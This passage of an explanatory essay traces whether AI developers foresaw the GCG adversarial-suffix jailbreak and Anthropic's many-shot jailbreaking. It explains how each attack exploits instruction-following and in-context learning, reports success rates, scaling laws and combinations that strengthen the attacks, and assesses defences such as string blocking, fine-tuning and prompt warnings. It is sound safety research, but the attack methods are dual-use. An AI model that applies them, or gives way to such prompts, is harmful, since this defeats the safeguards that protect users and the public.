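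The system card's 105 references give some idea of which research OpenAI had in mind. They include a 2022 Anthropic paper about red teaming by people and a 2022 paper, mostly by DeepMind researchers, about using one language model to find another's failures. OpenAI therefore knew of at least one way to search for harmful outputs automatically. But the list includes none of the research on adversarial images, universal triggers or gradient-guided text search described in earlier sections. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI did not expect such an attack, because a reference list reflects what a document discusses, and the people who wrote it may have known much more.

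OpenAI urged developers to make their tests open-ended enough "to detect unforeseen risks". The advice was sensible but too general to count as a prediction of the suffix attack.

### What the other developers were preparing for

In their July paper, Zou and colleagues wrote that most alignment training across the industry aimed to make models withstand "natural" attacks, in which a person tries to trick the model by hand. They based this on open models and on what companies had disclosed about closed ones. They thought this focus made sense because people were still the main attackers. They also described research on alignment and research on adversarial attacks as largely separate. Their paper looks more original if developers had overlooked automatic attacks, so they are not neutral, but OpenAI's account of GPT-4 fits their description.

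Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who conjectured in June 2023 that better text attacks might break aligned models, worked at Google DeepMind. The most specific public warning about automation therefore came from researchers at one of the companies the attack would affect. But the warning appeared in a research paper, which is little evidence of what the people responsible for Bard expected.

### Warnings from outside researchers

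By May 2023, outsiders had measured how often handwritten jailbreaks worked. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) reports an average success rate of 87.2% on GPT-4, but only 45.2% for requests for harmful content, which GPT-4 resisted much better than GPT-3.5 did. The study also found that ChatGPT sometimes produced prohibited content without a jailbreak. These results left little reasonable doubt that jailbreaks existed, but the study did not test whether a program could write them.

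The paper attributed GPT-4's greater resistance to a better understanding of what its output meant. If so, more capable models should also resist suffixes better. The July results only partly fit this prediction, because suffixes built on Vicuna alone had worked about equally often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Other researchers had warned about adversarial attacks in general. In a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine learning safety, Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt included resistance to adversaries among the problems the field still had to solve. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two years later. Schulman was the overall lead for its reinforcement learning and alignment, and OpenAI thanked Hendrycks as one of its outside testers. Schulman's involvement in both the paper and GPT-4 makes it very unlikely that OpenAI had forgotten about adversarial attacks,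 but it is much weaker evidence that anyone there expected one string to break several companies' chatbots.

The most useful outside work for predicting the suffixes appeared in early July 2023, about three weeks before they did. In *Jailbroken*, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt tried to explain why handwritten jailbreaks succeed. Chatbots are trained to predict likely text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that brings these objectives into conflict.

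Suppose a user makes a harmful request and adds an instruction to begin the answer with a phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and the model has learned to follow instructions like it. If the model writes the phrase, a refusal becomes unlikely, because text that starts by agreeing seldom goes on to refuse. The model can still refuse, but only by going against both its training to follow instructions and what it has learned about ordinary text. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called this failure "competing objectives". The suffix search exploits the same tendency to continue text consistently.

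Their other explanation was that refusal training covers a narrower range of inputs than pre-training does. For example, a model may have learned from the internet to read text in an unusual encoding but never practised refusing requests written that way, so it understands such a request and answers it. This could also help explain why gibberish suffixes work, if they take a request outside the range of inputs on which the model learned to refuse.

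Their attacks were mostly handwritten, but some of the templates worked on both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for most of the requests they tried. This was a reason, independent of the image research, to expect that one attack could work across many requests and models. If every company trains its chatbot to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, a prompt that uses those habits to overcome refusal may work on all of them. This reasoning applies less well to a meaningless suffix, which contains no clear instruction. They also argued that making models larger would not by itself remove either problem.

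Each of the four claims thus had some published support before the suffix paper, but for different kinds of attack. OpenAI had described how attacks on classifiers could be automated and could transfer between models. The evidence on aligned chatbots concerned prompts written by people. None of these statements included a prediction that a string found by a program using open models would jailbreak closed chatbots.

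### How the companies responded

Zou and colleagues seem to have given companies only a few days' notice before publication. Metz reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI learned of the methods earlier that week. If so, anything these companies published before late July was independent of this disclosure.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented briefly in the *New York Times*. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy and societal impacts, said the company was researching ways to stop such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". Hannah Wong of OpenAI thanked the researchers for the disclosure and said the company was "consistently working" to make its models more robust against adversarial attacks. Elijah Lawal of Google said Bard had important guardrails "like the ones posited by this research", and that Google would continue to improve them.

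None of the three companies claimed to have expected the attack. This is not strong evidence that they did not expect it, since a company that did might not say so, to avoid being asked why it had released a vulnerable product.

Wong and Lawal both implied that work was already under way. OpenAI had published research on adversarial examples since at least early 2017 and had experts attack GPT-4 before its release, so Wong's statement is fair if "adversarial attacks" has the broad meaning that OpenAI gave it in March. This record does not show that OpenAI had been defending its chatbots against automatically found strings. Lawal came closest to claiming that Google had already dealt with the problem, but the attack had just worked on Bard's public interface, so whatever guardrails Google had in place were not enough.

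In the same article, Meta defended releasing its models openly as a way to speed up progress and understand the risks better. The suffixes came from chatbots based on Meta's LLaMA, and critics were already saying that open release would spread powerful AI with few controls. The attack supported both sides, because open models had made it possible to attack closed ones but had also let university researchers find and report the weakness.

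People close to the companies spoke more freely. Aviv Ovadya, one of OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4, told Metz that the attack showed "very clearly" how brittle the defences were. OpenAI had used the same word in March, when it wrote that its models could still be "brittle on unsafe inputs" after training with human feedback. Somesh Jha, a professor who was also a researcher at Google, called the paper a game changer and thought the attack could force the whole industry to rethink its guardrails. His comment suggests that the result was news to at least one specialist with ties to Google, although he may not have worked on Bard's safety.

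### Blocking the strings

A company could also block particular suffixes. Zou and colleagues expected this and warned in their paper that their printed examples would "likely cease to function". OpenAI apparently did block them in ChatGPT after the researchers shared their findings. This comes from *AI chatbots can fall for prompt injection attacks, leaving you vulnerable*, an online article that seems to be a copy of Hunter's *Washington Post* story *Chatbots are so gullible, they'll take directions from hackers* (2023). OpenAI also said in the article that it was working to make its models more resilient.

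Blocking known strings is a reasonable first step because anyone can copy a published universal suffix. But blocking doesn't fix the weakness that the search exploits, and an attacker with an open model can run the search again. If a published example stops working after a week, that is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot has become more robust.

The block fit the plan that OpenAI had announced in March. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* said that, as long as jailbreaks existed, it would be important to monitor for abuse and be able to improve the model quickly. It recommended several layers of protection because OpenAI did not expect training alone to be reliable enough. OpenAI had thus prepared for a steady supply of new jailbreaks, whatever their source. This may be the best evidence of foresight in its documents, since OpenAI could expect some attacks to succeed without predicting any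 particular one. The plan was better suited to prompts that people wrote one at a time than to a program that could produce new ones on demand.

OpenAI has since described the problem much as it did in its 2017 post. On a page about prompt injection, it calls robustness to adversarial attacks "a long-standing challenge for machine learning and AI". Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. The earlier record supports OpenAI's description, since its researchers had written about the challenge almost six years before the company released ChatGPT, although they were writing about pictures and games.

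## April 2024: many-shot jailbreaking

Nine months after the suffix paper, Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends a long made-up conversation as a single message. The conversation shows an assistant answering harmful questions and ends with the attacker's own question. The model still refuses to answer after a handful of these examples, but often answers after hundreds.

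Many-shot jailbreaking uses in-context learning to get a model to comply. The model keeps whatever it learned about refusing, but the pattern of compliance in the prompt can outweigh that training.

### Longer inputs made room for the examples

Many-shot jailbreaking could not work until context windows grew. Anthropic contrasts the 4,000-token windows of early 2023 with the 10-million-token window described in a 2024 research report on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, a 2,500-fold increase.

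Anthropic's longest attacks with harmful requests took up nearly 70,000 tokens. The largest number of examples in its results table is 205, or roughly 340 tokens per example, so a 4,000-token context window would have held about twelve. Attacks with eight examples succeeded at most 1.2% of the time, and those with sixteen at most 5.9%. Someone who tried the attack on similar requests in early 2023 would probably have seen almost no effect.

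### Tests on Claude 2.0 and four other models

Anthropic tested the attack in three ways. The first test used about 10,000 model-generated questions, in four categories, that break the usage rules of large AI companies. The second used yes-or-no questions about unpleasant personality traits, such as psychopathy. The third used 568 harmless questions, and the attack succeeded if the model insulted the user.

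Claude 2.0 judged its own answers to the harmful questions, guided by about a dozen human-labelled examples. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test answers. It only had to separate refusals from potentially harmful answers, so a success doesn't mean the answer was accurate or useful to a criminal. The table gives the share of Claude 2.0's answers that were judged harmful.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
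|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Each rate is a share of 256 answers, so the rates in the first two rows differ by only one or two answers. The rates were still rising at 205 examples. Insults took fewer examples. About eight drew an insulting reply more than half the time, and 256 raised the rate above 90%.

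Anthropic tested other companies' models only on the personality questions, where it compared Claude 2.0 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the harmful answer nearly every time. But agreeing with an unpleasant statement is a much smaller failure than explaining how to commit a crime, and the rates in the table come from Claude 2.0 alone. Anthropic left out Google's models because they did not provide the probabilities needed for the measurements.

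A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best black-box attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on this model, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another accepts it, succeeded on 2%. The suffixes of July 2023 had worked on about 2% of requests to Claude 2, though with different requests and a different judge. The HarmBench result is a useful check on the original code and data, but it is not an independent replication because it came from the same team.

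The examples don't have to match the final question. When Anthropic asked deceptive questions after examples from all the other categories, the attack worked about as well as it did with deceptive examples. When the examples came only from the discrimination category, the attack failed. In most categories, leaving out the matching examples lowered the success rate, but adding more examples from the other categories still raised it. Anthropic suggested that a long enough prompt with varied enough examples could become a universal jailbreak.

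### How the probability grows

Success rates hide what happens when there are few examples, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand still looks like zero. Anthropic therefore also measured the loss of a harmful answer, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, as in the suffix search. Averaged over many questions, the loss after $n$ examples followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

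$C$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss falls as the attacker adds examples, and $K$ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on a log-log plot.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $C$ is 8, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is zero, so the loss is $8/\sqrt{n}$. With 4 examples, the loss is 4 and the probability of a harmful answer is about 2%. With 64 examples, the loss is 1 and the probability is 37%. With 256, the loss is 0.5 and the probability is 61%. The loss halves each time the number of examples quadruples, but the probability stays close to zero at first and then climbs quickly.

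Developers can therefore detect the danger from the loss before it appears in the success rate. A developer who measured the loss on short prompts might see it falling steadily and estimate how long a successful attack would have to be. That estimate could still be wrong, because the models' losses followed a straight line only after enough examples. For a family of older models, a modified formula that levels off as $n$ approaches zero gave Anthropic a better fit when there were few examples.

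Converting the loss into a success rate, as in the illustration, makes sense only for short answers such as "yes" or "no". For a long answer, the loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce one exact wording out of many possible ones, so it can stay in the hundreds even when the model often complies.

### Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve

Anthropic also tested the pre-trained model behind Claude 2.0 on six question-answering tasks unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic and common sense. The loss again followed power laws. This suggests that the attack depends on the same mechanism as ordinary learning from examples, although different mechanisms could produce curves of the same shape.

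The paper includes a simplified mathematical model of how such a curve could arise. Each example contributes a list of numbers describing the task, and one part of the network averages these lists. The more examples there are, the less the average fluctuates around its long-run value $v$. If $x$ represents the final question and $f$ gives the probability that the attack succeeds, the expected probability after $n$ examples is roughly

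$$\mathbb{E}[f_n(x)] \approx f(x+v) + \frac{c}{n}$$

where $c$ depends partly on how much the examples differ from each other. The gap between the probability and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Anthropic did not test whether real models work this way. The exponents it measured also varied with the size of the model, so this calculation may help to explain the shape of the curve but not how steep it is.

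In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents and so needed fewer examples. In the illustration, increasing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.75 would raise the probability that 64 examples succeed from 37% to 70%. Size did not have this effect on every task. For the older family of models, a formula in which size changes only the floor of the curve fit well on two harmless tests, of truthfulness and mathematics. Still, if larger models usually learn faster from examples, building them may also make this jailbreak easier.

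Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, proposed a different formula, which treats the examples as evidence about what task the model is meant to perform. As a simplified illustration, suppose that a model starts with odds of one in a million that the assistant in a text is one that complies with harmful requests, and that each example doubles those odds. After 20 examples, the odds are about even. If refusal training lowered the starting odds to one in a billion, the attacker would need only ten more examples.

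In controlled experiments, Arora and colleagues trained models to suppress a behaviour and then used examples in the prompt to bring it back. Their formula accurately predicted when the behaviour would return, but existing scaling laws fitted the data about as well, so the results don't show that models actually process evidence the way the formula describes. They do support the broader point that refusal training can leave a model able to produce a behaviour when prompted with examples of it.

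### No gradient and no substitute model

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker can send the examples directly to the target model, so the attack does not require the gradients, optimisation or substitute model used in the suffix attack.

Many-shot jailbreaking works on different models because they share the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which developers want and customers rely on. The leading explanations for why suffixes transfer involve shared flaws instead. Research on why image classifiers make the same mistakes therefore does little to explain many-shot jailbreaking, in which the model applies a useful ability where it shouldn't.

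A many-shot prompt is harder to block than a known suffix because it has no fixed string to filter. But its hundreds of readable harmful answers make it much more conspicuous than a twenty-token suffix. The basic many-shot attack also required API access, because websites such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert made-up assistant turns.

Anthropic tried combining many-shot jailbreaking with GCG by adding a GCG suffix to every question in the prompt. The suffix greatly raised the probability of a harmful answer when the prompt contained no examples, but helped much less in longer prompts. Anthropic speculated that the suffix worked only in certain positions. Adding a readable phrase of agreement before each answer instead made the attack more effective at every prompt length.

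### Training delayed the attack

A short enough context window would stop many-shot jailbreaking, but it would also remove a feature many users need. Anthropic therefore examined whether training could solve the problem. Ordinary alignment training made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but it did not reduce $\alpha$, so additional examples kept lowering the loss at much the same rate.

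Training on the attack itself had a similar result. Anthropic fine-tuned a model to give harmless answers after up to ten harmful examples, then tested it with up to thirty. The curve moved up, so the attack became harder at every length, but the curve's slope hardly changed. Reinforcement learning with a smaller version of Claude 2.0 on the same kind of prompt also left the slope unchanged.

Suppose training doubles $C$ in the illustration from 8 to 16. The attacker then needs 256 examples instead of 64 for a 37% chance of success. This could protect a model whose context window is too short for 256 examples. But Anthropic warned that an attacker could combine the examples with another jailbreak to bring the required number back down.

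One way of changing the prompt before the model processed it worked much better. Without a defence, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 61% of prompts with 205 examples. Anthropic first put twenty examples of refusals before the prompt, which lowered the rate only to 54%. It then put a warning about possible tricks before the prompt and a short reminder after it, which lowered the rate to 2%.

The paper is inconsistent about which questions this test used. The main text mentions only deception, while the appendix describes questions from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, since the table above gives an average of 59% across the four categories at 205 examples, and 73% for deception alone.

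Anthropic had not yet measured how much the warning would affect Claude's usefulness on ordinary requests. The 2% figure also comes from prompts that nobody had adapted to get round the warning. Tests with adapted attacks had exposed weaknesses in many image defences.

### Can training flatten the curve?

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a more encouraging result from training. They reproduced the power law on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples that mixed attacks and appropriate responses with ordinary conversations. Nina Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's paper, so this replication isn't fully independent either.

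The tests used a context window of 8,192 tokens, which fit 48 examples in most tests and 28 in one. Two other language models judged the answers to 100 attacks from each of four collections. The table gives the share of answers they found inappropriate, with a range where the two judges disagreed.

| Test collection | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 44–46% | 2% |
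| Harmful questions, second set | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 21–22% | 4% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 0–3% |

Fine-tuning also flattened the curve, contrary to what Anthropic had found. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to their training data. Half of the attacks they trained on used imitations in place of the real markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. They found that without these examples, the protection did not extend beyond the training set.

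The length of the training attacks may also matter. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 examples of harmful answers or 65 of insults, and tested on attacks with no more than 48. Anthropic had trained on attacks with 10 examples and tested on attacks with 30, which is a harder test of whether the protection lasts as attacks get longer.

Their projection suggests that fine-tuning may not always prevent jailbreaks. On the first set of harmful questions, the loss still fell slightly with each added example after fine-tuning. They estimated that jailbreaks would begin to work after about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the context window they used, but far less than the million tokens that some models could already accept in 2024.

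After the fine-tuning, the model refused fewer harmless requests and could still learn a new task from examples, which eases Anthropic's concern that a fix might damage in-context learning. In long everyday conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20% of the time.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tested a defence that requires no training. The company running the model removes the genuine turn markers from a user's message, so the attacker has to invent substitutes. This almost eliminated jailbreaks on the three sets of harmful questions, but 54% to 73% of the answers in the insult test were still inappropriate. They suspected that Llama 3.1 8B was too weak to make sense of the invented markers. Anthropic's results support this, since changing the labels had not slowed the attack on Claude 2.0 and had even seemed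 to help it.

### Results on later models

In November 2025, Shah, Wu and colleagues compared a new attack with many-shot jailbreaking in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*. They tested many-shot jailbreaking on 80 requests from HarmBench and counted a success only if the model carried out the harmful request. It succeeded 50% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Llama 3.1 8B, 22.5% on Qwen2.5 7B and 12.5% on Mistral 7B.

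Shah and colleagues also made the requests directly, without the examples. Gemini complied with 23% and Llama with 23.7%, so the examples roughly doubled the success rate on both. Qwen also complied with 23.7%, so the attack made almost no difference. Mistral complied with 58% of direct requests, far more than after the many-shot prompt. Long inputs may have made Mistral worse at the tasks themselves, since Shah and colleagues saw signs of this when they tried their own attack on it.

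Three of these are small open models, so the results are a poor guide to the largest current chatbots. The result on Gemini 2.0 Flash is more worrying, because Google released that model after Anthropic published the attack.

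## Whether many-shot jailbreaking was expected

Many-shot jailbreaking requires a model that learns from examples in its input and a context window that can hold hundreds of them. Developers had advertised both features. By the end of 2023, researchers had also published jailbreaks that used a few examples, and a theory of why longer prompts should work better.

In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, which made learning from examples widely known, OpenAI reported that the model did better on many tasks when the prompt contained more examples, and that larger models gained more from them. According to Anthropic, Xiong and colleagues found scaling laws in 2023 for how a model's loss on ordinary text falls as it reads more of it. Anyone who knew these results could have expected hundreds of examples to teach a harmless task better than ten, but the results did not show whether examples could also overcome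 training to refuse.

### A few examples were sometimes enough

Anthropic credits Rao and colleagues with proposing few-shot jailbreaks in 2023, and Wei, Wang and colleagues with studying them. Wei, Wang and colleagues called their version the In-Context Attack in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023). They chose 20 harmful requests from AdvBench and used the suffix attack GCG on Vicuna to obtain harmful answers. They then placed some of these requests and answers before a new request. The examples could be about a different subject from the new request, and an attacker could reuse them for any request and any model.

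The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded. The first four result columns are for AdvBench, and the last is for HarmBench.

| Examples in the prompt | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 | GPT-4, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% | 32% |
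| 15 | 89% | did not fit | 55% | 79% | 55% |
| 20 | did not fit | did not fit | did not fit | 81% | 65% |

GPT-4 complied with almost no AdvBench requests when given five examples, but with most of them when given fifteen. A researcher who saw this would have good reason to try more examples on any model that still refused. The three smaller models' 4,096-token context windows held at most 15 examples, so each example took up less than about 273 tokens. A 128,000-token window would hold more than 400 of them.

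We can't tell from these figures what anyone knew before Anthropic's post. Wei and colleagues first released their paper in October 2023, but the figures come from a revision that cites work from April 2024. The attack itself is older than Anthropic's post, since Anthropic cited it in the April 2024 version of its paper.

The results also complicate the claim that long inputs made this kind of attack possible. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers at most 5.9% of the time after 16 examples, while GPT-4 gave them 79% of the time after 15. The two teams used different requests and judges, so the gap may not mean that GPT-4 was much easier to jailbreak. But the number of examples an attacker needs clearly varies, and for some models it was small enough to fit in the context windows of early 2023.

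Wei and colleagues also tried a defence in which the developer places examples of refusals before the user's message. Two refusals cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 8% to 1% when the attacker used one harmful example, but only from 87% to 56% when the attacker used ten. They concluded that an attacker with more examples could override the safe ones. They did not discuss attacks with hundreds of examples, and their title emphasises how few the attack needs. If other researchers also valued short prompts, that may help explain why the long version came later.

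### A theorem about prompt length

In April 2023, a year before Anthropic's post, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offered a mathematical argument that alignment training leaves models open to attack. They treated a language model's output distribution $\mathbb{P}$ as a mixture of a badly behaved component $\mathbb{P}_-$ and a well-behaved one $\mathbb{P}_+$:

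$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the bad component's share before the model reads any prompt. Alignment training makes $\alpha$ small, but the theorem applies whenever $\alpha$ is above zero.

An attacker can raise this share by giving the model text of the kind the bad component would write. Each such sentence is more likely under $\mathbb{P}_-$ than under $\mathbb{P}_+$, so, as in Arora and colleagues' formula, it counts as evidence, here that the bad component is producing the text. If $\beta$ is the average strength of that evidence per sentence, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, the bad component's share after $n$ sentences is roughly

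$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\log(1/\alpha)-\beta n}}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 5 and $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 18, so the bad component starts with a share of about one in 66 million. Its share is about 5% after three sentences and about 88% after four.

To state the result exactly, Wolf and colleagues gave every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Let $\gamma$ be a negative number that the bad component's average score never exceeds. The theorem states that some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any positive $\epsilon$, and that the number of sentences this prompt needs is

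$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The bad component has to behave badly after every possible prompt, including an instruction to behave well. Its sentences also have to remain distinguishable from the good component's by at least $\beta$ on average, however long the prompt becomes. Wolf and colleagues describe a weaker version in which the evidence from each sentence shrinks as the prompt grows. They left the question of whether real models divide into components like these to future work.

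The researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. There is no natural way to extract a bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used that as a stand-in. When they tested agreeableness, about three sentences from the stand-in were enough to make the original model disagreeable. This shows that the process can occur in a real chatbot, but a disagreeable remark is far easier to produce than accurate instructions for a crime. The theorem is only about how text scores on a behaviour, so it does not imply that the model's harmful answers would be correct or useful. It also would not apply to a behaviour that training had removed completely.

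### How close the theorem came to a prediction

The prompts in this theory closely resemble many-shot prompts, since both consist of text showing the unwanted behaviour. Wolf and colleagues also analysed ordinary conversations, and found that an attacker needs more text in them because the assistant's good replies count as evidence for the good component. Many-shot jailbreaking avoids this problem because the attacker also writes the assistant's replies.

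The theory predicted prompt length less well. Wolf and colleagues estimated values of 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$ on Llama models. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, those values imply that a jailbreak needs at most seven sentences. A developer who trusted these estimates would have thought a 4,000-token window was already dangerous and had no reason to expect a new problem at 100,000 tokens. The theory also predicts that the bad component takes over abruptly, within a sentence or two, whereas Anthropic measured a gradual power law.

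Wolf and colleagues reason in their discussion that a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt to misbehave, "so limited prompt lengths may serve as guardrails in theory". This implies that longer context windows would weaken the protection, which is very close to what Anthropic later found. But the quoted sentence may not have been in the original April 2023 paper, because it comes from a revision that includes later experiments on Llama 2.

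### What developers wrote about longer inputs

Developers were expanding context windows during the same months. In May 2023, Anthropic announced in *Introducing 100K Context Windows* that it had raised Claude's limit from 9,000 tokens to 100,000. It suggested uses such as summarizing annual reports and finding risks in legal documents. To demonstrate the larger window, Anthropic changed one line of *The Great Gatsby*, and the model found the change in 22 seconds. Anthropic did not discuss safety in the announcement, although the new window was large enough for the longest many-shot prompts it later tested, which were nearly 70,000 tokens long.

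OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) introduced a preview of GPT-4 Turbo in November, with a context window of 128,000 tokens. OpenAI mentioned moderation for its image generator and legal protection for customers facing copyright claims, but no risks from long inputs. OpenAI cut the price of input to one cent per 1,000 tokens, so a 70,000-token prompt cost about 70 cents. Anthropic used this preview as the version of GPT-4 in its many-shot tests.

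Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) raised Claude's limit to 200,000 tokens. Anthropic did report tests on long documents, but they measured accuracy, such as how often the model wrongly concluded that a document supported a claim. The post states a general ambition to build the safest AI systems in the industry but does not consider whether long inputs could help an attacker. In a follow-up, Anthropic reported that a small change to the prompt raised Claude 2.1's accuracy at retrieving a sentence from a long input from 27% to 98%. This result shows how much the wording of a long input can matter, though Anthropic was studying reliability rather than attacks.

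Competition probably encouraged this focus on usefulness. In his blog note *Introducing Claude 2.1*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that Claude had lost one of its "key differentiators" when GPT-4 Turbo offered a longer context window, but now had the longer one again.

Google came closest to raising the safety question. In February 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Our next-generation model*, with a standard window of 128,000 tokens and a preview of one million for selected customers. They described the company's usual safety tests and added that it was "developing further tests that account for the novel long-context capabilities" of the model. Google therefore recognised that its existing safety tests might not be enough for long inputs, but it did not name a particular danger, and it began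 the preview while it was still developing the new tests.

In the same announcement, Pichai and Hassabis rightly praise in-context learning, the ability that many-shot jailbreaking exploits. Given a grammar manual for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into it about as well as a person using the same manual.

Google's remark about further tests is only weak evidence that it foresaw the attack. The remark appeared less than seven weeks before Anthropic's post, and Anthropic had privately briefed other developers before publishing, so Google may have already heard about the attack or may have reached the idea independently. The lack of such a remark in the other announcements is also weak evidence that those companies didn't foresee the attack, because product announcements are meant to attract customers, and a company could have been testing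 long inputs for safety without mentioning it there.

### How Anthropic presented the discovery

Anthropic published its finding on 2 April 2024 and said it had already put some protections in place on its own systems. It gave four reasons for publishing. It wanted other researchers to help find a fix, since the problem was not trivial. It had already shared the details confidentially with academics and competitors, and hoped to encourage a culture in which companies tell each other about such weaknesses. It thought others would probably discover the attack soon, if they hadn't already, because it was very simple and researchers had studied short versions of it. Finally, it judged that models at the time did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, so it was better to work on jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived.

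The third reason fits awkwardly with the post's conclusion, in which Anthropic said that "positive, innocuous-seeming improvements to LLMs" can have unforeseen consequences. If other people were likely to find the attack soon, its ingredients must have been fairly obvious. Both statements can be true, because developers may not have foreseen the attack when they lengthened their context windows, even if the published evidence would have allowed them to.

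In the paper, Anthropic describes the attack as a "fruit-fly" for long-context vulnerabilities, meaning a simple case that is easy to study. The team had thus set out to look for weaknesses in long inputs. By then, at least some people at Anthropic suspected that longer windows would give attackers new methods. Anthropic does not say when they began to suspect this, so it is unclear whether anyone there did so in May 2023, when the company released its 100,000-token window.

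### The precedent was in-context learning

Longer inputs do help attackers, but the argument for this from research on adversarial images doesn't fit many-shot jailbreaking. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, an attacker gains power as the number of inputs grows, so by analogy a chatbot that accepts more tokens should be easier to attack. The analogy fails here because nobody optimises the individual tokens of a many-shot prompt.

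The record of adversarial images was more useful for judging proposed fixes, since it gave good reason to doubt that training on a known attack would stop stronger versions of it. But this lesson helps only after someone has found the attack, and it does not suggest filling a prompt with examples as an attack.

The people who came closest to predicting many-shot jailbreaking started from in-context learning. Wei and colleagues knew that models learn tasks from a few examples, and asked whether models could learn to behave maliciously the same way. Wolf and colleagues adapted their proof from a mathematical theory of in-context learning that three of them, Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua, had published in 2023. Wei and colleagues used the same theory as a model for their theorem about how many examples an attacker needs. Anthropic wrote that many-shot jailbreaking "can be seen as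 a special case of in-context learning".

A forecaster in late 2023 would still have had to guess how refusal training would work on very long inputs. A model might have learned to treat each additional harmful example as further evidence of an attack, making it more likely to refuse longer prompts. The theorem ruled this out only by assuming that bad text always strengthens the bad component. Settling the question required an experiment, and since May 2023 Anthropic had had a model that could take in long enough prompts.

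## 2023 to 2026: how suffixes have transferred and how defences have fared

Zou and colleagues based their transfer results on three separately built suffixes and a fourth that combined them. Three searches are too few to show how often a new search would produce a suffix that transfers, or which models would resist it. Researchers later ran many more searches on a wider range of models and found that transfer was less dependable than the July 2023 results suggested.

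### A test on thirteen open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (where "universal" means transferable between models), Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran GCG on three of the model combinations that Zou and colleagues had used: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and those two plus two sizes of Guanaco. They built three suffixes on each combination and tried them on 13 open models. They measured how far each suffix raised the share of harmful answers, so a model that complied without any suffix did not count in the attack's favour. They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to identify harmful answers.

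Some of the suffixes worked on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but the average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-beta. Developers had trained these three for safety with reinforcement learning from human feedback or a related method, which rewards preferred answers. Models that had only learned to imitate sample answers, such as Vicuna, were much easier to attack.

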